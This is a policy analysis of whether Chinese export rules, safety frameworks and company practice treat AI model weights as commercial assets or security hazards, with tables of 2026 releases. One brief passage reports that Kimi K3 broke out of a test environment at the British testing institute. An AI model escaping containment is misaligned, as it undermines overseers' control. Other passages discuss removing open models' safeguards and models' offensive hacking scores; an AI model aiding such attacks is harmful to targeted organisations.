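The ranking test is the best evidence that officials want to protect a lead, because a model can drop out of the top ten without becoming any less capable. The relevant rankings also include safety, so on a literal reading a developer could need a licence because its model was among the ten safest in the world. A rule aimed at dangerous models would be unlikely to require a licence for that reason.

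The ministry's promise to remove technologies that are "not advanced or backward" (不先进或落后) from the catalogue also supports reading it as a list of assets. A country loses little by selling technology that its rivals have already surpassed, but a hazard such as a poison remains dangerous even after someone invents a stronger one. Software is a partial exception because defenders can repair the flaws that an old model finds, which makes the model less dangerous.

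The compute threshold is better evidence that official texts treat weights as hazards. The 2023 American order that introduced the figure used it to decide which developers had to report their safety tests to the government, and Chinese officials may have adopted it for similar reasons. But they could have adopted the figure for a different purpose, and the Chinese draft uses it to require an export licence rather than a safety test.

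One AI entry has little to do with either commercial value or dangerous abilities. The ministries would ban exports of certain highly accurate systems for detecting AI-generated fakes. These systems can hardly hurt anyone directly, but an adversary with a copy could adjust its fakes until they passed. The likely aim is to keep China's defences secret, which is a state security interest.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

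Trade officials focus on what leaves the country, so TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is a better source for the hazard rationale. It covers many kinds of AI risk, including risks inside China, but it is guidance rather than law. The committee has published a version each September since 2024, and research institutes and companies helped write the latest one under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

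TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) treats the theft of model parameters mainly as a loss of property. The committee grouped parameters with a model's structure and functions as core algorithm information that attackers might steal or alter. It warned that this could infringe intellectual property and leak business secrets. It also mentioned unreliable outputs and system failures, which would result from tampering rather than copying. The passage does not mention that a thief might use the model to harm others.

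The committee recognised in the same version that AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. But it treated this as a risk of people misusing AI and did not connect it with the theft of parameters.

Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, published on 15 September 2025, put more emphasis on open models. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* attributes the update partly to lightweight open-source models, which had made AI easier to adopt. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control.

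Sheehan and Singer say version 2.0 also went significantly further on weapons misuse. The committee now warned that extremists could obtain weapons knowledge from AI and undermine existing arms controls. This is close to the hazard rationale for guarding weights, which is that whoever holds a model can get dangerous knowledge from it.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that flaws in chips, scheduling platforms and computing networks could let attackers steal weights, alter models or hijack training. It classes this as a risk to computing infrastructure and does not explain why theft would matter. The passage doesn't mention intellectual property, which version 1.0 did, or misuse of the stolen model. TC260 may simply have moved the subject to a chapter where engineers could deal with it.

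Version 3.0 also compares open and closed models. The committee warned that users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards and that nobody can update every copy. It also criticised closed models, because the vendor alone designs their safeguards, outsiders struggle to audit them and users cannot adjust them. The committee treated the inability to update every copy, which makes open release irreversible, as one weakness among several. Its first priority in the document is to promote AI innovation.

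The chapter on cybersecurity comes closer to treating AI as a hazard regardless of who holds it. It warns that attackers can now carry out complex attacks by giving instructions in ordinary language, and could build and spread autonomous cyber weapons. But the warning is about AI in general and does not identify published or stolen weights as the source of these capabilities.

The committee also proposed grading AI risks by the setting in which a system is used, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. The intelligence criterion overlaps with the export draft's tests of size and ranking, but none of the committee's criteria compare a model with foreign competitors. The CAC's technical advisers therefore seem to focus more on what a system could do, while the trade ministry focuses more on whether China is ahead.

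Version 3.0 of the framework groups the theft of weights with some countries' use of export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. OhmyNews's *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을...* (2026), a Korean commentary, argues that China sees AI risk as technology escaping the order of state and society, and American controls as one of the causes. Many of the framework's concerns, such as illegal content and supply cuts, are about neither stolen property nor dangerous weights.

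### How China reacted to American controls on weights

On 13 January 2025, China's commerce ministry objected to new American export controls on AI chips and model parameters. According to People's Daily Online's *China firmly opposes U.S. restrictions on AI exports* (2025), a spokesperson accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security and misusing export controls. The ministry also complained that the rules applied outside American territory and obstructed other countries' normal trade with China.

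The ministry objected to limits on the spread of American weights without separating them from the limits on chips, and it treated parameters as something that countries should be free to trade. If China had feared powerful weights in anyone's hands, it would have had some reason to welcome the limits on weights, or at least to distinguish them from those on chips.

This evidence is only moderately strong. The American rules sorted countries into groups and mainly threatened China's supply of chips, so the ministry had good reason to oppose the package whatever it thought about weights. Governments also tend to call a rival's controls protectionist even when they justify their own on security grounds.

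By October 2026, however, the ministry was proposing its own control on weights, with the same compute threshold as the American rule. The draft exempted models that were already public, as the American rule had. The ministry defended the draft as consistent with international practice and said it targeted no particular country, but the promise to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization means that China, like the United States, would not treat every destination alike.

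In September 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun described AI as a "precious asset shared by all humanity" and called for safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Guo was arguing for a larger United Nations role in AI governance. Taken literally, his statement implies that China should not keep AI from its rivals, but it does not explain the export rules that followed a month later.

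### The case that officials are guarding an asset

The asset reading can explain the duty to register a change of control. Suppose a foreign investor acquires A's developer, and the weights stay on the same cluster in Hangzhou behind the same safeguards. The acquisition gives few new people the ability to misuse the file, but it lets a foreign owner decide how to use A and receive the profits from it. The owner might later order a copy for itself, so the duty has some bearing on misuse, but loss of ownership is the more direct concern.

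HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), from a Hong Kong news site, calls the technologies listed in the draft China's core family property (核心家底) and strategic assets that the state should protect. The writer recalls that Chinese solar companies sometimes exported technology and production lines and ended up creating their own competitors. The commentary also presents the controls as leverage against American restrictions on chips and design software. Such leverage depends on having something others cannot easily get, so this argument also treats the technologies as assets.

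Analysts quoted by the state newspaper Global Times mostly spoke in similar terms and wanted to prevent the "outflow of core technologies". Cui Fan, a professor of international business, said the catalogue would safeguard China's economic and technological rights and interests. He also hoped it would keep the most advanced technologies from being "cherry-picked" by foreigners.

Zhao Qiuyan, a researcher at an industry portal, instead told the newspaper that listing AI technologies would prevent both proliferation and harm to international peace. But "proliferation" can also refer to commercial loss. An unnamed solar executive in the same article worried that "disorderly proliferation" would make new technologies lose momentum.

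None of these people drafted the rules, and commentators may find it easier to celebrate a national lead than to discuss a danger. Their remarks show that it is respectable in China's public debate to read the rules as treating weights as assets, but the thresholds are much stronger evidence of what the ministries intended.

### The case that officials fear a hazard

If the draft treats weights as hazards, the most plausible explanation is that the ministries identify the clearest dangers separately and use size, compute and rank to catch powerful models whose abilities nobody has yet measured. A developer knows a model's parameter count from the start, but testing whether the model can attack a power grid takes time and skill. Jincheng Tongda & Neal likewise identify sensitive uses and training data, alongside technical ability, as the draft's main criteria. The easier procedure for publication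 would still give officials notice of a release and a chance to ask whether the model belonged in a prohibited category.

Experts in China have argued for stronger precautions against the misuse of AI. In March 2026 a security centre at Tsinghua University published *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, a report on misuse by terrorists and other non-state actors. The report followed talks in Munich with the American think tank Brookings and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation group. One chapter is about whether China and the United States can limit the danger together.

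In April, the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin met in London with foreign colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. According to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), they warned in a statement that non-state groups with limited skills could have some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. Prominent Chinese experts therefore already shared the concern about non-state actors that the ministry expressed in October.

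Official documents had been more cautious. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that China's arms control white paper warned about AI combined with dual-use chemicals, but did not discuss AI-assisted cyberattacks or other weapons of mass destruction. A major state-affiliated think tank rated loss of control over very advanced AI as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the risk unlikely in the near future. It also tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

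These priorities match the October draft fairly well. The ministries proposed a specific ban on malicious code, which experts could already test, but no comparable rule for general-purpose models that might one day escape control. The hazard reading therefore works well for cyberattack tools. Its weak point is still the automatic licence for publishing weights, because early notice gives officials little power to prevent harm unless they can test a model before its release and refuse the licence.

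### Is it a false choice?

Xi Jinping said in 2020 that "intellectual property protection weighs on national security", and that strict protection was necessary to safeguard core technologies and prevent major risks. ChinaTalk takes this to mean that Xi does not see protecting technology and preventing danger as separate justifications. On this view, losing a leading model to a rival is a security risk even if the rival uses it only to make better products.

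The objection is right about many real cases. If a foreign army stole A, China would lose an advantage and face a more capable opponent. Encrypting the file and limiting copies would help with both problems, and a company would not need to know which one its regulator cared about more.

Under Xi's argument, losing technology is a kind of security risk, though a model can still be valuable or dangerous without being both. The argument weakens the hazard reading more than the asset reading, because if "national security" includes a technological lead, officials can sincerely use the phrase about weights without believing that terrorists would want them.

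The difference still matters when the two aims require different rules. Suppose a small Chinese company has a model with 30 billion parameters that is mediocre at most tasks but unusually good at helping people make chemical weapons. The model is worth little to China's economy and meets none of the draft's thresholds for large models. None of the prohibited AI entries that Akin describes concerns chemical weapons. A state that treated weights as hazards would want to restrict this model before A, and would want its developer to protect it from thieves in China as well as abroad.

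The distinction also affects what agreements China could reach with other countries. If Chinese officials see the weights of leading models mainly as assets, a theft from an American laboratory hurts a rival and may even benefit China. If they see the weights as hazards, a criminal group that steals an American model threatens China too, and the two governments have a reason to help each other keep their models secure.

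## How Chinese authorities and companies have handled weights in practice

Chinese developers published several of the world's largest models during 2026, often after announcing the date. There is no public record of an official stopping a release, but officials discussed limits with companies in private, and the companies began to weaken some of their models' abilities before release.

### Open and closed releases in 2026

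| Date | Model | Total parameters | What the developer did with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | DeepSeek V4 | Under 2 trillion | Published them |
| 27 July | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Published them 11 days after launch |
| August | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | Under 2 trillion | Published them after security reviews |
| 13 August | Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 2.4 trillion | Published them |
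| 4 November | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | Published them 11 days after launch |
| 16 November | Alibaba's Qwen4-Max | 2.4 trillion | Kept them private |
| Early December | MiniMax's M4 | 2.74 trillion | Promised to publish them |

Some of these models were close to the best in the world. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua, reported that the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in overall intelligence, behind two closed American models. Xinhua presented the release as a way to give poorer countries affordable AI, and criticised Western companies for keeping their best technology to themselves.

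Official media did not change their tone after the October draft. On 27 November, the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, praised Moonshot in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) for publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is over the draft's size threshold. The article argued that open models help developing countries and let companies keep sensitive data on their own servers. It did not mention the proposed export rules or any danger from publishing weights.

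Other companies, such as ByteDance, keep their best models closed, while Alibaba has switched between releasing and withholding its own. Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher who edits DigiChina, wrote in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* that shortly before April 2026, Alibaba had kept its top model proprietary for the first time. He and others wondered whether the government was behind it. When DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai kept publishing their models, he concluded that Alibaba had probably made a business decision.

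Alibaba had sold some of its "Max" models only as online services in 2025, so the open release of August 2026 was the exception. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts the closed release with earlier Qwen flagships, but Alibaba was also returning to an older practice. Neither Stan nor Bloomberg's account of the launch reports a reason from Alibaba.

Alibaba has an obvious commercial reason not to publish the weights of Qwen4-Max. It charges US$1.50 per million input tokens and US$4.50 per million output tokens for the model, and other cloud companies could offer it for less if they had the weights. Alibaba promised smaller open versions, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. In early December it released one with 35 billion parameters, about 1.5 percent of the flagship's total.

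### The July 2026 consultations

In early July, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had spent the past month talking with leading companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Officials from the planning agency also took part. The report, carried by The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, relies on people who were not authorised to speak. Neither the government bodies nor the three companies responded to Reuters.

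The Financial Times published a broader account on 21 July, citing two people involved in the discussions, according to Entrepreneur Asia Pacific's *China Weighs Export Curbs on Advanced AI Models and Chip Designs*. According to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), the newspaper reported that officials were considering whether to stop foreigners from downloading the weights of the most advanced models while still letting them use the models online. Officials also reportedly asked about limits on sending training data abroad, on foreign takeovers of start-ups, and on foreign manufacture of Chinese-designed chips.

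The October draft makes it possible to check parts of both accounts:

| Reported proposal | Unnamed sources | What the October draft contains |
|---|---|---|
| Limit foreign access to the most advanced models | Three, Reuters | Export licences for the core technology of large models |
| Include more open models as well as closed ones | Two, Reuters | Both, but with an automatic licence for open release |
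| Stop foreigners downloading top weights, but keep online access | Two, Financial Times | Online access stays outside the controls, and downloads remain possible |
| Make leaks or theft of AI technology a national security offence | One, Reuters | Nothing |
| Restrict who may fund AI start-ups | One, Reuters | Registration if control passes to a foreigner, but no general funding rule |

The draft broadly matches the reports based on two or three sources, except that it would not ban foreigners from downloading the weights of top models. It also uses the technology export catalogue, which the Financial Times had identified as a possible legal instrument. The claims from a single source remain unconfirmed. The proposal on theft would in any case have needed a statute rather than an export catalogue.

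The July reports and the draft differ most on downloads. Companies had reportedly warned regulators that tighter controls would slow innovation and make it harder to win users abroad. Their objections may have persuaded the ministry to offer automatic licences. But officials may only have been testing the idea of a download ban in July, in which case the draft was not a retreat.

Reuters also cited a public summary, in a Supreme People's Court journal, of a roundtable on open-source AI held in May. Legal experts there proposed three tiers. Basic open-source tools would require only a filing, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models could not be released publicly or would have to stay in China. This is stricter than the October draft, which has no comparable tier for general-purpose models. The summary is better sourced than the accounts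 of the private meetings, but it records experts' suggestions rather than official decisions.

Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried about Anthropic's Mythos, an American model that is very good at finding software flaws, because they feared Washington might use it against China. This shows concern about what a model can do in a rival's hands. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, concluded that China needed its own Mythos. That would be a reason to guard such a model's weights closely as a strategic asset that China wants to have.

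### What changed after 16 October

Developers kept publishing weights after the draft came out. Six days later, iFlytek open-sourced a 293-billion-parameter model, according to Global Times' *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model* (2026). Moonshot's release in November is better evidence, because iFlytek's model was far below the size threshold. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that Moonshot put its flagship's weights on Hugging Face while the ministries were still taking comments. At 16-bit precision, the files total about 5.6 terabytes, according to ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

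There is no public report of whether Moonshot registered the release under the temporary rules, or whether officials discussed it with the company beforehand.

The clearer change was in the models' capabilities. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks but kept the material for general coding. Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

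The company tested the result on its own benchmark, in which a model has to find and exploit software vulnerabilities in a controlled environment. ITHome reproduces scores for other open models on the same test:

| Model | Score on Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the safety measures | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as published | 81.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% |

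On these figures, the unfiltered version would have been better at hacking than DeepSeek's open model, while the published version was slightly worse. This fits Moonshot's stated aim. But nobody has independently verified the results, and the published model was still better at these tasks than its predecessor, so Moonshot had only slowed the growth of its open models' hacking ability.

Other companies took similar steps. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. Alibaba kept training data on finding and fixing software flaws for Qwen4-Max but removed data meant to improve the model's attack skills, according to Stan. Alibaba also added training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It took these precautions even though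 it was keeping the weights private.

Moonshot must have decided on the changes before the proposed export ban on AI that can attack critical systems was drafted, although Ding and Anderson present them as following it. The ban gave companies a good reason to be careful, but Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 24 October, only eight days after the draft. It could hardly have filtered its data, retrained the model and compared two versions in that time. It may have acted earlier because it had heard what officials were planning, or because of concern about its previous model.

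That concern was public. The British and American government institutes that test AI, UK AISI and CAISI, had examined Kimi K3's hacking abilities between its launch and the release of its weights (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Ding and Anderson report that K3 also broke out of a test environment at the British institute, but did not try to attack other companies' websites. In October, the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. Z.ai had reviewed GLM-5.3's security and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the model in August, two months before the draft.

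Filtering training data is a reasonable precaution for an open model because users can't switch it off. But someone with the weights can still train the model on hacking material. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that the method balanced cost and effectiveness well but could not eliminate the risk.

Some releases may have slowed for reasons unrelated to Chinese law. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes the delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5 to new American limits on the use of data centres abroad and to measures by OpenAI and Anthropic against distillation. A gap in releases after October is therefore poor evidence that Chinese officials were holding models back. Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips as domestic computing advances* reports that MiniMax planned to publish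 M4, which suggests that companies still expected to be able to release very large models.

### Does official restraint mean that officials saw little danger?

Webster argued in July that the Chinese government already had the power to limit open releases. Since it had not done so, he thought officials were probably not worried enough about the security risks to block the releases.

The claim that Chinese authorities had the power to intervene is mostly right, though the tools were awkward. The catalogue had no entry that clearly covered a general-purpose model, but the commerce ministry could have asked the State Council to approve a temporary restriction, and regulators could have called a company in for a talk. They also had time to act, because Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and didn't publish the weights until 27 July. The ministry's consultations were reported that same month.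 Foreign institutes carried out a preliminary assessment between the launch and the release of the weights, so Chinese officials could at least have asked for a delay.

Officials' beliefs are harder to infer. They may have taken the danger seriously but decided that the benefits were larger, because open models were bringing Chinese companies users and influence abroad. People's Daily cites government figures of more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models worldwide.

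Officials may also have needed time to write a rule. The ministry was consulting companies by June or July and published a draft in October, which is quick for a new kind of export control. If so, the open releases of DeepSeek V4 in April and Kimi K3 in July show little about official views, because they came before the government had settled on a policy. But this explanation fits later releases less well. The ministries' draft proposed automatic licences for open release, which suggests that they wanted most publication to continue.

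Another possibility is that the agencies are divided. The commerce ministry drafted controls while the party newspaper celebrated open weights, and the planning agency said in early November that it was speeding up safety standards for AI developers. These positions could reflect different priorities, or they could be parts of one policy, since the commerce ministry itself supports open-source AI and the planning agency took part in the July meetings. There is no good public evidence that one agency wanted to stop a release and another blocked it from doing so.

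Informal pressure could also make the state look more relaxed than it was. If an official had asked Moonshot in the summer to remove hacking data from its next model, the removal would have looked to outsiders like a voluntary safety measure. Nothing published shows this happened, but Chinese regulators often prefer private talks to formal orders.

Webster's conclusion therefore needs to be narrower. Officials probably did not consider the general-purpose models released by early December dangerous enough to justify giving up the benefits of openness. They may have been much more worried about particular abilities, especially hacking, for which they proposed a ban. They may also want to remain able to restrict open models later. The columnist Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, argues that Beijing is making clear that it could close off the supply of open models, but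 is not doing so. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, likewise considered the alarm over the draft overblown, and relayed the view that it might be aimed more at sales like that of Manus.

### Travel limits on researchers and founders

Authorities have reportedly also tried to limit and monitor travel by people who know how leading models work. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of February 2025 that officials had told prominent AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Travel was not banned outright, but those who went had to report their plans before leaving and describe afterwards what they had done and whom they had met.

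According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information. They also had a fear largely unrelated to protecting models, that the United States might detain an executive as a bargaining chip, as many in China believe it did when Canada arrested Huawei's Meng Wanzhou in 2018.

Two weeks later, the technology news site The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely and that the company's parent, High-Flyer, was holding their passports. This report also relied on unnamed people. If it is accurate, the company was enforcing the restriction, but it is unclear whether officials had ordered it to. The reported limits on two Manus founders in 2026 are also uncertain, because the commerce ministry said it was unaware of them.

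No published order sets a general travel ban for AI researchers at private companies. The reports of travel restrictions are plausible, since the law allows exit bans on security grounds and requires people who handle state secrets to get approval before leaving China. But they are not good evidence that officials were trying to protect weights specifically. An engineer could help a foreign competitor by describing training methods, failed experiments and plans for the next model from memory, and publishing a model's weights reveals little of this information.

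### What developers have promised

Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was the only company from mainland China among the 16 original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories agreed to invest in cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights". The promise would not cover weights that a company has already released. It is voluntary, and it sets no security level, deadline or inspection that would let an outsider judge whether a company has kept it.

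The commitments also required each company to publish a framework for managing severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, listed 12 companies with such policies in December 2025, and Zhipu was not one of them. Zhipu's security reviews of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 are some evidence that it tests models before release, but they do not show how it guards its unreleased weights.

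In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed safety commitments drawn up by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a body with close government ties. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about their safety work. The promise to protect infrastructure should cover the servers that store weights, but it is worded so broadly that ordinary compliance with the Cybersecurity Law might satisfy it.

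The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, published a more detailed document, the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, in July 2025. It covers risks such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. For each kind of risk, it describes a "yellow line", which is an early warning, and a "red line" that developers should not cross. It recommends security measures against model theft as well as safeguards in training and deployment. This is close to the hazard rationale, because the precautions depend on how dangerous a model is.

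The laboratory applied part of the framework in a technical report the same month. Its researchers tested a range of leading models and found that none crossed a red line or the yellow line for cyberattacks. They could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. The models of late 2026 are much more capable than those tested. The tests measured what the models could do, not how well companies guarded them. The framework does not bind other developers.

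### Thefts, sabotage and court rulings

There is no widely known case of someone stealing the weights of a leading Chinese model, and there appears to be no public case of Chinese authorities penalising a developer for failing to secure its weights. This does not prove that every developer complies, because local police do not publish all their decisions, companies have strong reasons to keep thefts quiet, and inspectors may never have looked at how developers store their checkpoints.

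The best-known insider case in China involved sabotage. In October 2024 ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a model's training, and it later sued him in a Beijing court for RMB 8 million. It denied online rumours that the damage had affected more than 8,000 processors. ByteDance did not accuse him of taking the weights, but someone who can interfere with a training run may also be able to copy its checkpoints, so a developer should limit what staff can do on a training cluster.

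Chinese courts have protected model parameters as commercial property. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for the company behind Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese video app, in a dispute over a filter that turned users' faces into comic drawings. A competing app, B612, offered a very similar filter. The court found that the competitor had used the structure and parameters of Douyin's model, and that this was unfair competition.

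The ruling did not depend on treating the parameters as a trade secret, so a developer might be able to sue a rival that copied its model even if the model had been inside an app on millions of phones. The court was concerned with the money and work that Douyin had invested. This is a nearly pure example of the asset rationale, since nobody had to argue that the comic filter was dangerous. The ruling gave the filter's owner a right to sue but created no duty to guard the file.

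A dispute in July 2025 showed how difficult it can be to prove copying. An anonymous group compared statistical patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, and claimed the similarities showed that Huawei had built on Alibaba's model. Huawei denied this, and other engineers questioned the method. Since Alibaba had published its weights, the argument was about credit and licence terms rather than theft. But a developer whose unreleased model was stolen might have to rely on the same kind of comparison if a suspiciously similar model appeared later.

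### How licence contracts treat weights

Companies that sell models usually protect weights more precisely in contracts than the law requires. According to a Chinese-language guide to AI licensing on Mondaq, developers who install a model on a customer's machines typically encrypt the weights file or package it in a container, a sealed bundle of software. The guide advises the parties to list exactly what the customer will receive, and the developer to list what it is not licensing, such as source code, training data, future versions or, for API customers, the weights.

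Contracts then restrict what the customer may do. According to the guide, common terms include:

- no reconstruction of the model's parameters through bulk prompts or other automated queries;
- no use of its answers to train a competing model;
- no removal of watermarks, safety filters or access controls;
- no access for outside contractors unless the developer approves, or at least unless they accept the same confidentiality and security duties as the customer.

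Most of these terms prevent a customer from becoming a competitor. The guide connects the ban on removing safety filters with the developer's legal responsibilities as well as its control over the technology. A contract can also restrict uses in high-risk fields such as medicine. However, the developer can enforce these terms only against someone it can identify and sue, so they would do little against a thief who copied the weights from the customer's server.

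Fine-tuning complicates ownership. Suppose the grid company pays for file C and supplies the records used to train it. Training may slightly change nearly all of A's parameters, so no separate part of C contains only the grid company's contribution. The guide describes two common solutions. The parties can own the tuned model jointly, but they then need rules on who may use or sell it. Or the developer can keep the original model while the customer owns the changes, which do not work without it. Either way, the contract should specify who may run the complete file.

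Open-weight licences also contain commercial conditions. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that anyone may use, modify and redistribute K3.1 Pro, with two main exceptions. A company that offers the model to others as a service and earns more than US$20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Products with over 100 million monthly users, or monthly revenue above US$20 million, must display the model's name. These conditions let Moonshot publish its weights and still seek payment from large cloud companies. Alibaba avoided competition from such companies by keeping Qwen4-Max closed.
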